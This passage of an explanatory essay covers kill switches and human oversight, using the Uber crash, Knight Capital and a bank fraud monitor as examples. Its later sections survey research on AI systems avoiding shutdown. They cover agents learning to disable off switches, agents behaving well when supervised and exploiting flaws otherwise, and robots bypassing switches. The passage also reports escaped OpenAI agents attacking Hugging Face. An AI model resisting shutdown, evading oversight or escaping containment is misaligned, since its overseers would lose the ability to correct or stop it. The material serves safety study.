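| 0.2 | The suppression ends, an alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer, at 39 miles per hour |

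Uber had added the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The delay gave the software time to verify the hazard, much like the bank's second check. But it used up most of the remaining 1.2 seconds, and the car travelled about 19 metres during the delay. When the delay ended, the software still didn't brake hard, because Uber had designed it to do so only if braking could prevent the collision entirely.

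The operator had been streaming a television show on a phone and had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start to respond. It named the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system, and described the prolonged distraction as a typical effect of complacency. Uber's cars had travelled the route about 50,000 times. Earlier in the same trip, the operator had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road without incident.

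The NTSB also blamed Uber's inadequate safety culture. About five months before the crash, the company had reduced the crew from two operators to one. Its supervisors rarely watched video from the cameras inside the cars. Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking to avoid possible radar interference. After the crash, Uber restored the second operator and Volvo's braking, removed the one-second delay, and installed a camera that alerts both the operator and a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds.

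The repeated changes of classification were evidence that the software could not identify the object ahead. An alert based on them might have reached the operator more than two seconds before the software could no longer avoid the collision. But if such changes were common on ordinary trips, these alerts would have produced many more false alarms.

### When to escalate and when to act automatically

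Escalation means passing an unanswered alert to someone else after a fixed time. If two people on duty each miss 10% of alerts, and their misses are independent, both will miss only 1%. It is safer for the bank to make one person responsible, with a short deadline, than to alert both at once. Alerting both would avoid the wait, but each might assume that the other was responding.

Automatic action makes sense when people would take too long and a mistaken action costs little. In the broken feed example, people take about 70 minutes after a confirmed alert to decide on a rollback. If each additional missed fraud costs 900 euros, the fault costs 3,750 euros an hour, so an immediate rollback would save about 4,400 euros. With one real fault and 3.6 false alerts a month, automatic rollback is worthwhile if a needless rollback costs less than about 1,200 euros. Without confirmation, the rollback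 would happen an hour earlier and save about 8,200 euros, but the bank would make 360 needless rollbacks a month, and each would have to cost less than 23 euros for this to be worthwhile. Confirming alerts first can therefore make automatic action worthwhile, provided the harm builds slowly enough to allow the delay.

A self-updating system also needs protection while people investigate an alert. The bank could automatically skip the nightly refit whenever a serious alert is open, so that the payment monitor doesn't learn from faulty data. If the alert is false, the monitor is only a day out of date. *Deployment and Monitoring of AI systems* suggests using performance limits to decide whether to retrain a model or return to an earlier version. Automatic retraining is riskier than skipping a refit, however, because if the cause is a broken feed or poisoned data, the model would learn from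 the bad data. A person should usually decide whether to switch off the monitor altogether, because the bank would then need a fallback.

In a car, harm can occur within seconds, before even a well-organised chain of people can respond. The software has to brake, and an alert to the operator can only supplement that.

### Green's argument against relying on human oversight

Many laws and official guidelines assume that a person can catch an algorithm's mistakes. Green examined 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms and argues that most of the evidence contradicts this assumption. Some policies restrict decisions made solely by a machine, but an agency can get around this restriction by having someone approve each decision without real scrutiny. Others let officials override the algorithm, but people are bad at judging when to do so. US judges, for example, often override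 recommendations to release defendants, and often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

Stricter policies require "meaningful" oversight, in which officials understand the algorithm and consider all relevant information. Green objects that explanations don't reliably help people use an algorithm's predictions and can increase their trust in wrong ones. Green also argues that such policies make faulty algorithms seem safe and shift the blame from the leaders who chose them to frontline staff. Green proposes that agencies justify each algorithm in writing, with evidence that any planned human oversight works, and obtain public review and approval before using it.

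There is evidence that people sometimes oversee automated systems well. Green acknowledges a study of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. The nurses who responded to alarms for lethal heart rhythms in 1.2 minutes also did well, although they weren't correcting an algorithm's advice.

Defenders can also blame poor working conditions rather than human limits. Uber left one person to watch a system that rarely failed, and the company seldom checked whether that person was paying attention. A second operator and a camera might well have prevented the crash. But defenders who say this accept much of Green's argument, because the organisation then has to show that its oversight works. The NTSB also concluded that humans are very poor at monitoring automation for failures.

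A stronger reply is that Green's argument is about a different task. Green defines human oversight as human judgment at the moment an algorithm makes a particular prediction or decision. An engineer who receives an alert about the system doesn't have to judge thousands of individual cases, and may have an hour to examine logs and compare the current model with a reference version. People may be much better at this, but there is little direct evidence because few developers have tested monitoring in live production, as Naveed and colleagues found. Green's demand for evidence therefore applies here too. A bank can provide some of that evidence by planting faults and recording how long its staff take to fix them, at least for the kinds of fault it has thought to plant.

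## What a kill switch must do

To stop a system in an emergency, the person on duty at the bank needs a kill switch that works even if the software has frozen or an attacker controls it. Cutting the payment monitor's connection to the payment network meets this requirement, but a "stop" command in the monitor's own menu doesn't, because a faulty monitor might fail to carry it out.

People often use the term loosely for other ways of limiting a system:

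| Action | What it means at the bank |
|---|---|
| Pause | The monitor stops scoring payments but stays loaded, ready to continue |
| Throttle | The monitor may block at most 50 payments an hour |
| Withdrawn permissions | The monitor still scores payments but can no longer block them |
| Rollback | An earlier version replaces the current one |
| Orderly shutdown | The monitor finishes the payments in its queue, saves its records and closes |
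| Kill switch | Someone cuts the monitor off from outside, whatever it is doing |

These actions can overlap. Withdrawing permissions works as a kill switch for blocking payments if a separate program can revoke the monitor's access to customers' accounts within a second. Perez points out that this also works on AI agents. A model only outputs a request, such as to send an email, and an ordinary program with access to the email account carries it out. Revoking that program's password stops the emails, whatever the model outputs.

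### Stop categories and the dead man's switch

Machine builders distinguish three ways to stop a machine, which Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* defines for robot arms. A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately. A category 1 stop brings the machine to a controlled halt and then cuts the power. A category 2 stop also brings it to a controlled halt but leaves the power on.

According to JVL's *Emergency stop considerations*, part of a motor manual, an emergency stop must override every other function and must be category 0 or 1, depending on a risk assessment. Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations* treats category 1, which brakes the machine before cutting power, as the usual choice. Category 0, which cuts power at once, can be more dangerous because braking often needs power. A heavy roller may keep turning for many seconds after its motor loses power, while a powered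 brake could stop it in one or two. Category 0 is better when the electricity is the danger, as in an electrical fire, or when the controller that would manage the braking has failed.

A chemical plant must be stopped even more gradually. Perez explains that an abrupt halt can release the heat and pressure that the running process controls, causing a runaway reaction or a leak of toxic gas. Operators therefore shut the plant down in a fixed order, with automatic valves as a backup.

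A dead man's switch stops a machine when a person stops signalling. On many trains, the driver has to hold down a handle or pedal, and releasing it applies the brakes. This can fail, as it did in 2003 near Waterfall, south of Sydney, when a train driver died of a heart attack and his body kept the pedal pressed. Many trains now also require the driver to respond to a signal every minute or so. The US workplace safety agency OSHA describes a three-position switch for people who work close to a robot. The robot can move only while the worker holds the switch in the middle position, so it stops if the worker lets go or clenches a hand in panic.

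The bank could build a software version in which the monitor's permission to block payments expires every ten minutes unless a separate program checks recent results and renews it. Blocking would stop even if nobody noticed a fault. But a broken network cable would also stop it, and a program that renewed the permission without checking anything would have the same weakness as the pedal at Waterfall.

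### What counts as a safe state

The EU AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to halt it in a safe state. Perez notes that the Act doesn't say what counts as one. The answer depends on what the system was doing and on what else can do that work:

| System | If someone simply cuts it off | A safer state |
|---|---|---|
| Ventilator that adjusts itself to the patient | A patient who can't breathe unaided gets no air | The machine continues on fixed settings and calls staff, who have a hand-operated bag ready |
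| Self-driving car in motion | The car may coast or stand in fast traffic | A separate, simpler controller slows the car, turns on the hazard lights and stops it away from traffic |
| Trading system | Orders already sent can still trade, and the firm keeps what it has bought | The firm sends no new orders and cancels open ones, and traders reduce its holdings |
| Electricity grid controller | Power stations follow old instructions while demand changes | Local automatic controls and human operators keep supply and demand in balance |

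For the ventilator, the kill switch should cut off the learned adjustments and leave the air pump running on fixed settings. Those settings are safe only for a while, because the patient's condition may change. The same is true of fixed instructions for the grid, since those that suit demand at 3 a.m. may be badly wrong a few hours later.

Stopping a car immediately is sensible in a car park but dangerous on a railway crossing. The controller that stops the car therefore needs working sensors to detect where the car is, and it should not share the fault that made the stop necessary.

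A trading system may have no completely safe state. Selling unwanted shares quickly may push their price down, but the price may also fall while the firm waits. The best the system can do is stop adding to the risk and let people deal with what remains.

### Stop acting, stop learning, undo what was learned

A system that learns from its cases needs three separate controls. The bank can stop the monitor from acting by withdrawing its permission to block payments, stop it from learning by cancelling the nightly refit, and undo what it has learned by restoring an earlier version.

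Doing only one of these can leave the problem in place or make it worse. If the bank stops the blocking but lets the refit continue, the monitor keeps learning from poisoned data and will be worse when blocking resumes. If the bank stops only the learning, the monitor keeps what it has already learned.

Cancelling the refit is usually the least disruptive of the three, so the bank should do it first. Whether to stop the monitor from acting depends on what would replace it. Suppose a healthy monitor catches 400 frauds a day, a contaminated one catches 350, and the bank's emergency rule, which holds large transfers to new recipients, catches 250. Switching from the contaminated monitor to the rule would let through another 100 frauds a day, which at 900 euros each would cost 90,000 euros a day. The bank would do better to keep the contaminated monitor running, without further learning, for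 the hour or two it takes to restore a clean version. The rule would be the better choice if criminals were exploiting the gap in the monitor's detection on a large scale, or if the monitor were wrongly blocking thousands of honest payments.

### Restoring the version from day 11

Suppose criminals begin feeding the monitor misleading payments on day 12, and staff discover this on the morning of day 30. The refit on the night of day 11 produced the last version based only on clean payments, and the 18 versions since then are all suspect.

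Restoring day 11's version also discards what the monitor learned from legitimate purchases over the next 18 days. If a popular retailer opened on day 15, the restored monitor has never seen purchases made there. If it flags 500 of those purchases a day, a tenth of its flags will fall on honest shoppers until it learns about the retailer again.

The next refit could contaminate the restored version that same night. If each refit uses the last 30 days of payments, the next one will include the misleading payments from day 12 onwards. The bank must therefore exclude those payments from the training data before it restarts the refit. It must also check other systems that stored the monitor's results, such as a list of trusted recipients based on low scores.

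Restoring an earlier version does not correct past decisions. By the morning of day 30, contaminated versions have scored about 17 million payments. If they missed 50 extra frauds a day, 850 thefts have already happened. The bank can run the restored version on the old payments to look for these thefts, but much of the money will be gone.

Staff can find the day the contamination began by testing old versions on a fixed set of planted frauds. They start with day 15's version. If it passes, they test one from the middle of the later period, and if it fails, one from the middle of the earlier period. Halving the range each time finds the first bad version in at most five tests, instead of 29.

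This works well if the damage appears suddenly and lasts, but it is harder to tell when a slow attack began. Suppose each contaminated refit makes the monitor miss five more of 500 planted frauds, and staff ignore total losses below 25 because uncontaminated updates also cause small changes. The version from day 16 is the first to fail, so the bank would restore day 15's version, which has already learned from four days of misleading payments.

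The payment records may give a better date. If the misleading payments came from a group of linked accounts, staff can look up when those accounts first made such payments. Staff may have missed other accounts that started earlier, so the bank might go back a few more days to be safe. Restoring day 8's version instead of day 11's would discard three more days of learning from honest payments.

All this depends on the bank having kept the old versions. If it stored only the last 14, the oldest would date from day 16 and all would be contaminated. The bank should keep versions for longer than its slowest check takes to reveal a problem. Since customers in the earlier example report only 60% of frauds within 30 days, it should keep them for several months.

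### Knight Capital

An old version can also be dangerous because its surroundings have changed, as happened at the trading firm Knight Capital on 1 August 2012. Knight's system was automated but did not learn. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes the incident.

Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In 2003 the firm stopped using a feature of the router called Power Peg, but left its code on the servers. In 2005 it moved the function that told Power Peg when an order was complete, and didn't test whether the feature still worked. In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused Power Peg's activation signal for another purpose. A technician didn't copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

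When the market opened at 9:30 on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth server, the signal activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it received no instruction to stop. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

Knight had received a warning. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. At the opening, senior staff saw large holdings building up in one account. But their screen didn't show the account's limit or raise alerts, and its figures lagged when trading was heavy.

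While the router kept trading, Knight's technology staff tried to find and fix the fault. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Incoming orders still carried the reused signal, which then activated Power Peg on those seven servers, as it already had on the eighth.

The bank could make a similar mistake with its version from day 11. If the bank renamed a data field on day 20, the old version may no longer find the information it needs. Before relying on the old version, staff should run it on current payments for a few minutes without letting it block any.

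By the time the orders stopped, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold short about $3.15 billion of shares, which means it sold shares it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million, an average of about $10 million for each of the 45 minutes, though the final loss also depended on what it received when it disposed of the shares.

A simple automatic limit could have prevented most of this. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the holdings built up, but had not connected it to anything that could block orders. The holdings grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so they would have passed the limit in under a second. A limit that low might sometimes have stopped normal trading, because the account also held positions from other sources, but a $100 million limit would still have stopped the router in less than a minute.

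Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups, but none for the router. The SEC found that Knight had not given its technology staff clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case. Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the findings.

### Kill switches in financial regulation

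The US market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, was already in force when Knight failed. *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (Federal Register, 2010) records its adoption, and the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, still listed it in July 2026. The rule requires brokers with direct market access to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or appear to be mistakes or duplicates. A broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them. The rule also covers crypto assets that legally count as securities, according to FINRA's *Market Access Rule*.

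The US rule mainly aims to stop bad orders before they leave the firm. EU law also explicitly requires a kill function. Better Regulation's *Article 12 Kill functionality* shows that, since 3 January 2018, firms that use algorithmic trading have had to be able to cancel immediately any or all of their unexecuted orders on any or all trading venues. They must also be able to tell which algorithm, trader or client was responsible for each order, because otherwise they couldn't cancel only the faulty ones. The British version, *Article 12 Kill functionality*, has the same wording.

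ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, explains in *Kill functionality* (2017) that a firm may combine several switches and procedures instead of using a single switch, provided that one decision can withdraw all of its orders or any subset. It also recommends gradual procedures where a sudden withdrawal could disrupt the market. This is a concern with large firms such as Knight, which accounted for about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares.

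Trading venues need a kill function too. Under the FCA's *Article 18 Prevention of disorderly trading conditions*, a venue must cancel a member's unexecuted orders if the member asks and is technically unable to do so itself, if the order book contains erroneous duplicates, or after the venue or a regulator has suspended trading. A firm whose own systems have failed can therefore still have its orders cancelled by the venue. Britain plans to move these provisions into its financial regulator's rulebook, with a final policy due in the first half of 2027, according to A&O Shearman's *UK FCA consults on equity market transparency and considers market structure developments*.

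Cancelling unexecuted orders alone would not have saved Knight, because its router kept sending new ones and the market had already executed millions. Knight also needed to block new orders, and even then it would still have owned the shares it had bought. A February briefing from the European supervisor ESMA (2026) covers controls on orders, testing and outsourcing, and touches on the growing use of AI in trading.

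### Choosing the trigger and the scope

Knight's losses show why some switches have to be automatic. At the average rate, the firm would have lost about $50 million even if someone had taken only five minutes to understand the problem and disconnect the router. The bank's contaminated monitor does its damage over weeks, so a person has time to compare it with the alternatives. The bank could still use an automatic trigger for sudden faults. If the monitor normally blocks 50 payments an hour and starts to block 50 a minute, a separate program could withdraw the monitor's permission to block and alert the person on duty.

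A kill switch's scope should match the fault. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its AI models. Perez reports that Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. Similarly, a bank that can switch off only its entire monitor would stop monitoring all payments when a fault affects just one kind. Separate switches for each kind of payment would help, but staff under pressure might choose the wrong one, so the bank also needs a switch that stops everything.

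### Independence and authentication

A kill switch should not depend on anything that the fault it responds to could also disable. If the switch runs on the same server as the monitor, a frozen server disables both. Shared networks and login services create the same risk. In process plants, engineers often design safety equipment so that losing power or signal moves the plant towards its safe state. Independence matters even more if an AI system might act to avoid being switched off.

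The switch must also check who is using it. Perez describes an AI agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative rights because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. But a slow check can defeat the purpose of an emergency stop. Escalators have no such check, so anyone can press the stop button. Washington's transit authority once chose not to publicise its escalator buttons because it feared pranks, and ordered prominent signs only after an escalator had strangled a rider.

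The bank can make the monitor easy to stop and hard to restart. For example, any engineer on duty could stop it with a physical key kept in the control room, while a restart could need two managers. This makes sense only if a needless stop does fairly little harm, which depends on having a good fallback. Who should have the authority to order a stop is a separate question.

### Fallback and evidence

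The payment software needs a default for when it receives no score. If it lets every payment through, the bank misses the 400 frauds a day that the monitor would have caught. If it blocks every payment, a million payments fail. The emergency rule is a compromise that needs no learned model. The reference version would probably catch more fraud, but if a broken data feed caused the current version to fail, the reference version may fail too.

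A shutdown can destroy the evidence of what went wrong. Cutting the power erases anything held only in working memory, and a rollback may overwrite the faulty version. Disconnecting the server from the network usually stops the harm without erasing the server's memory. Staff should copy the current model, its settings, the logs and the recent training data before they restore anything. If the machine is causing physical harm, they should cut the power even if that destroys evidence.

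### Drills and restarts

Practice can make people much quicker to use a switch. After the fatal escalator accident in Somerville in February 2026, the transit authority ran a campaign telling riders to use the stop button. In July the same escalator trapped another person, and someone stopped it within about two minutes. This is only one case, and news coverage of the earlier death may also have made riders quicker to act.

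A drill can cause harm. Knight lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011 after a weekend disaster-recovery test, because one of its trading desks mistakenly kept using the test data on Monday morning. The bank should plan the end of a drill as carefully as the beginning. It could start with 1% of payments at a quiet hour, check that the emergency rule takes over, and then confirm that no test settings remain.

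Before a restart, staff should know what caused the problem, or at least have removed the suspect data and shown that the restored version finds the planted frauds. The system can then return in stages, first scoring payments without blocking any. Anthropic restored access to its withdrawn models in stages, after training a filter that blocked the demonstrated method of bypassing their safeguards. Perez notes that laws on stopping AI almost entirely neglect returning a system to service. The bank also needs a lock to prevent accidental restarts, such as the one that briefly put Microsoft's Tay back online.

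### What a switch cannot do

The harm a system does before it is stopped depends on how long people take to notice the problem and how fast the switch works. At the bank, people discovered the misleading payments 18 days after they began. Cutting the switching time from ten minutes to one second would have made almost no difference. Detecting the attack a week earlier would have prevented about 350 of the 850 extra thefts.

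Some actions also can't be reversed. Even after stopping the monitor, the bank can't recover money that thieves have withdrawn in cash. An AI agent may have sent instructions or scheduled tasks that other programs will carry out after it stops. Staff have to find and cancel each of these, which they can do only if the agent's actions were recorded.

A switch may also stop only one copy of a system. Many organisations keep a standby server that takes over automatically when the main one fails. If the bank cuts off the main server, the standby may start the same faulty monitor seconds later, so the switch has to cover both. A supplier can't stop copies of its model that customers run on their own servers. The developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download, can remove the file from its website but can't switch off the copies already in use.

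People who see the harm may not know where the system is running. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents that had escaped from a test environment attacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to Perez, Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Hugging Face had no way to switch off the agents themselves.

Stopping a system can cause new harm if others depend on it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, list human dependence among the reasons a simple off switch may not be enough. Perez imagines an AI agent that diverts electricity from the desalination plants supplying most of a country's drinking water. Halting the agent wouldn't restart the plants, which would need days to recover. Israel has this kind of dependence, and in September 2026 a bloom of bacteria, with no AI involved,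 shut down most of its desalination capacity.

Finally, attackers can target the switch. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware, later named Triton, built to reprogram the controllers meant to bring the plant to a safe state. They discovered it only because it accidentally shut the plant down. An attacker might instead want to trigger a stop. If criminals know that the bank's emergency rule holds only transfers above 5,000 euros, they could set off the automatic trigger and then steal 4,900 euros at a time. The bank should therefore keep the details of its fallback secret, limit how long it runs without review, and treat any unexplained stop as a possible attack.

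## Whether a learning system can come to avoid being switched off

Besides attackers, the system itself might act against a kill switch. In a 1951 radio talk, which Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues quote in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Alan Turing imagined people controlling intelligent machines by "turning off the power at strategic moments". Some researchers argue that a capable machine would have a reason to prevent this, even if nobody had programmed it to preserve itself. The argument has four premises:

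1. The system pursues a goal, meaning that it picks actions by how much it expects them to advance that goal.
2. It would achieve less of the goal if somebody stopped it.
3. It can represent the stop, meaning that it has information about the possibility and can use it in choosing actions.
4. It can affect the stop, because at least one of its possible actions makes a stop less likely.

If all four conditions hold, the system will rate an action that makes it less likely to be stopped above an otherwise equal action that doesn't. The computer scientist Stuart Russell sums this up by saying that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. Here, words such as "goal" and "prefer" describe how the system selects actions, not whether it has feelings.

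### Which systems the argument fits

None of the premises holds for the bank's payment monitor. It calculates scores by a set procedure and doesn't compare actions by their consequences. The nightly update fits the monitor to recent payments, and a shutdown tomorrow wouldn't make that fit any worse. The payment records contain nothing about the kill switch, and the monitor can only output scores. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind. MuZero acts as if it wants to win, but it has no information that people could shut it down and no way to prevent them from doing so.

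A capable AI agent may meet all four premises. Suppose the bank asks a language model to clear a backlog of disputed payments and gives it access to email and the bank's servers. It could read a message saying that staff will stop it at 5 p.m., and it could change the schedule or ask someone for more time. The third and fourth premises therefore hold.

The first two depend on what training has produced. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that an agent may have several goals, including respect for people's wishes. Staying on would help the bank's agent clear the backlog, but it would conflict with an instruction to stop, and the argument doesn't show which goal would prevail. Thorstad disputes the claim that people would struggle to stop an AI system that was about to cause an existential catastrophe, but expects even critics to accept that some systems will resist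 a stop in some situations.

Some researchers have tried to show mathematically that most possible goals favour avoiding shutdown. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that we can infer little from this about how a particular agent will behave. Thorstad makes a similar objection to a theorem by Krakovna and Kramar, which assumes that a system is equally likely to learn any goal that fits its training. On that assumption, an agent that had learned not to steal garden snakes might well steal an albino one, because it had never encountered one in training. Modern AI systems generalise better than that, though not perfectly.

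### How interruptions become training data

A system can also learn to avoid stops without representing them. This can happen in reinforcement learning, where a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and comes to favour the actions that earn more. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and brings it in, so the robot earns nothing. If both jobs take equally long, going outside earns 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors. The person only wanted to keep the robot dry, but the interruptions became part of its training data. A robot that could disable its off switch might learn to do so in the same way.

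Orseau and Armstrong's remedy begins with how the interruption works. When someone presses the button, the software temporarily overrides the robot's choice of action, for example by making it stand still. Whether the robot learns from this depends on the learning algorithm. Two classic algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, both keep a table of how much reward to expect from each action in each situation. After each step, they adjust the entry for the last action towards

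reward + γ × value of the next action

where γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Q-learning uses the value of the best next action in the table. Sarsa uses the value of the next action the robot actually takes, even if the software forced it.

Suppose the robot is at the door, and stepping outside earns nothing. Once outside, carrying a box is worth 1 and standing still is worth 0. If γ is close to 1, Q-learning assigns stepping outside a value of about 1, because carrying a box is the best action there. Sarsa assigns it about 0.5, because the software forces the robot to stand still half the time. Sorting boxes inside is worth 0.6, so a robot trained with Q-learning goes out and one trained with Sarsa stays in. A small change fixes Sarsa, which is to update using an action drawn from the robot's own policy instead of the forced one.

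*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) attributes the difference to Sarsa being "on-policy", meaning that it learns the value of the behaviour it is following. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, show that this can't be the deciding factor, because the repaired Sarsa is also on-policy but ignores interruptions. The result depends on whether the update takes the overrides into account. In their test with an off switch, Q-learning and the repaired Sarsa learned to leave the switch alone. Ordinary Sarsa learned to disable it, as did an evolution strategy, a method that searches for the behaviour that earns the most reward overall.

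The drawback of an agent that takes no account of overrides when it learns is that it also can't learn to avoid damage that changes its actions in the same way. In another test, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its actions became random. The two algorithms that left the off switch alone drank the whisky, while the two that disabled the switch avoided it.

In a third test, a supervisor checked the agent's behaviour in simulation before letting it act for real. The task had a flaw that the agent could exploit for extra reward. Q-learning exploited the flaw in both settings, so the supervisor kept catching the agent. In all 100 training runs, the evolution strategy learned to do the task as intended in simulation and exploit the flaw in reality. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning arguably preferable here, although it earned less, because it made the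 flaw obvious.

Orseau and Armstrong's guarantee holds only if the agent keeps trying every action in every situation, so the button can't work every time during training. The chance that a press works must start below 100% and approach it only gradually. Under one schedule that satisfies the proof, about 7% of presses would still have no effect after a million steps. That may be acceptable in a simulator, but a live system would need a separate switch that always works.

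Orseau and Armstrong also leave open whether developers can easily make every algorithm safely interruptible. *AI Safety Gridworlds* lists policy-gradient methods, which developers often use to train language models, among those that are not safely interruptible without modification.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ask when an agent that does plan ahead would have a reason to leave its off switch working. In their game, a robot tries to do what is best for a person but isn't sure what that is. It can act at once, which bypasses the switch; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or defer, by proposing the action and letting the person allow it or press the switch.

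Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Acting at once is worth

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7

A perfect human allows the action when it is good and presses the switch when it is bad, so deferring is worth

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9

The robot does better by deferring, even though it is already 90% sure that the action is good, because the person's decision contains information. If a random event such as lightning operated the switch, it would block good and bad actions alike, so waiting for it could never be worth more than 7.

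People also make mistakes. One who errs 10% of the time blocks a tenth of the good actions and allows a tenth of the bad ones, so deferring is worth

0.9 × 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0.1 × (−20) = 7.9

That is still better than acting at once. With a 25% error rate, deferring is worth only 6.25, so the robot does better by bypassing the switch. The two options are equally good at an error rate of about 18%.

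Growing certainty also removes the reason to defer:

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Act at once | Defer to a perfect human | Defer to a human who errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 7.9 |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 8.45 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 8.89 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

The benefit of deferring to a perfect human shrinks from 2 to zero. If the human errs 10% of the time, the robot does better by acting at once when it is more than about 94.7% confident.

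A system is sometimes right to bypass its off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. But overconfidence can lead a system to bypass the switch when it should defer to a person. Suppose a good action is worth 10, a bad one −20 and being switched off 0, and the person errs 10% of the time. A robot that is 99% confident its action is good will act without deferring. If the true probability is 90%, it will get 7 on average, when deferring would have given 7.9.

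*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that a robot with too much uncertainty is too inefficient to be useful because it defers so readily. But some uncertainty is essential when people make mistakes. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves this for a version of the game in which the person also communicates preferences to the robot.

The game rests on two optimistic assumptions. The first is that the robot can learn what the person wants only from whether they use the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source of information might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself. The bank's agent, for example, could read customers' complaints. The second assumption is that developers have already given the robot the goal of serving the person, which is probably the hardest part.

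### Thornley's theorems

Thornley doesn't assume that the agent wants to serve anyone. The theorems show what follows if an agent's preferences meet certain conditions, most of which look harmless. For example, an agent that prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C.

The first theorem concerns an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone or make a press more or less likely. The agent will try to prevent a press if it prefers what happens when nobody presses the button, and to cause one if it prefers what happens after a press. The theorem assumes that the agent cares only about the results, not about whether it has interfered with the button.

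The second theorem suggests that a useful agent will rarely be indifferent to the button. Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts, and it can discover zero to five in either a short run or a long one. For runs of the same length, it prefers more facts to fewer. If it is indifferent between three facts in a short run and two in a long run, it must prefer three in a long run to three in a short one. It can be indifferent in at most six of the 36 possible pairings of a short-run outcome with a long-run outcome. This assumes that, for any two outcomes, the agent either prefers one or treats them as equally good.

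According to the third theorem, patient agents will also make sacrifices to influence whether the button is pressed. Suppose an agent would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, and doesn't mind whether it is shut down now or after an idle day. It will then give up today's 50 facts to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from discovering 101 tomorrow. Developers want patient agents because long tasks require patience, but more patient agents will sacrifice more to keep running.

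Thorstad mainly objects that the first theorem leaves out the request to stop. A dog would rather eat what it finds in the street, but a trained dog drops it when told to. Likewise, an agent might prefer to keep running unless someone asks it to stop. A request is also evidence that continuing could do harm. An agent that cares about people's wishes will not be indifferent to whether it has interfered with the button, so the theorem does not apply to it.

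Thornley doubts that developers could be confident of having trained such an aversion into an agent. If they penalised it for physically blocking the button, it might learn to avoid only that, and could still mislead the person, make threats or build a copy of itself without a button. The aversion might also be too weak to outweigh an unusually good chance to achieve its goal. Thorstad replies that this matters only if the agent is otherwise disposed to resist, which nobody has shown. But obeying requests to stop isn't all a kill switch needs, because an agent that always obeys them might still act so that nobody makes one, just as a dog that drops food on command may learn to eat it out of its owner's sight.

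Thornley favours training agents to have no preference between runs of different lengths. According to Thorstad, Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents to behave almost like this in simple grid games. Thorstad objects that such an agent would choose at random between a short run and a long one even if the long one achieved far more. That would matter for an agent that had to decide how long to work, but it would matter less at the bank, where staff can decide.

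### Conitzer's proposal

Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, develops others' earlier proposal to make shutdown a system's main goal and useful work its second. Such a system does best by working while it can't reach its off switch, and shuts itself down if it becomes capable enough to reach it.

The system would run inside two nested sandboxes, which are restricted computing environments. The inner one would be deliberately weak, with the off switch just outside it, and the outer one would be as strong as possible. Developers would make sure that any worrying ability also gave the system an easy way to reach the switch. If they worried about unrestricted web access, for example, they could set up a web page that shut the system down as soon as the system visited it.

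Conitzer raises the main objection, which is that the proposal requires strong assumptions. Developers must anticipate every dangerous ability and build an easier route to the switch for each. Abilities must grow gradually enough for developers to test a system that can reach the switch before they build a dangerous one. That system must use the switch immediately, without first doing harm to make sure it is shut down. Finally, people must stop building stronger systems once one has shut itself down, although they would be tempted to strengthen the inner sandbox and try again.

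Conitzer also warns that people could come to depend on a system that works for years and then finds a way to shut itself down. A bank that relied on such a system would need a fallback in case this happened.

### What language models have done

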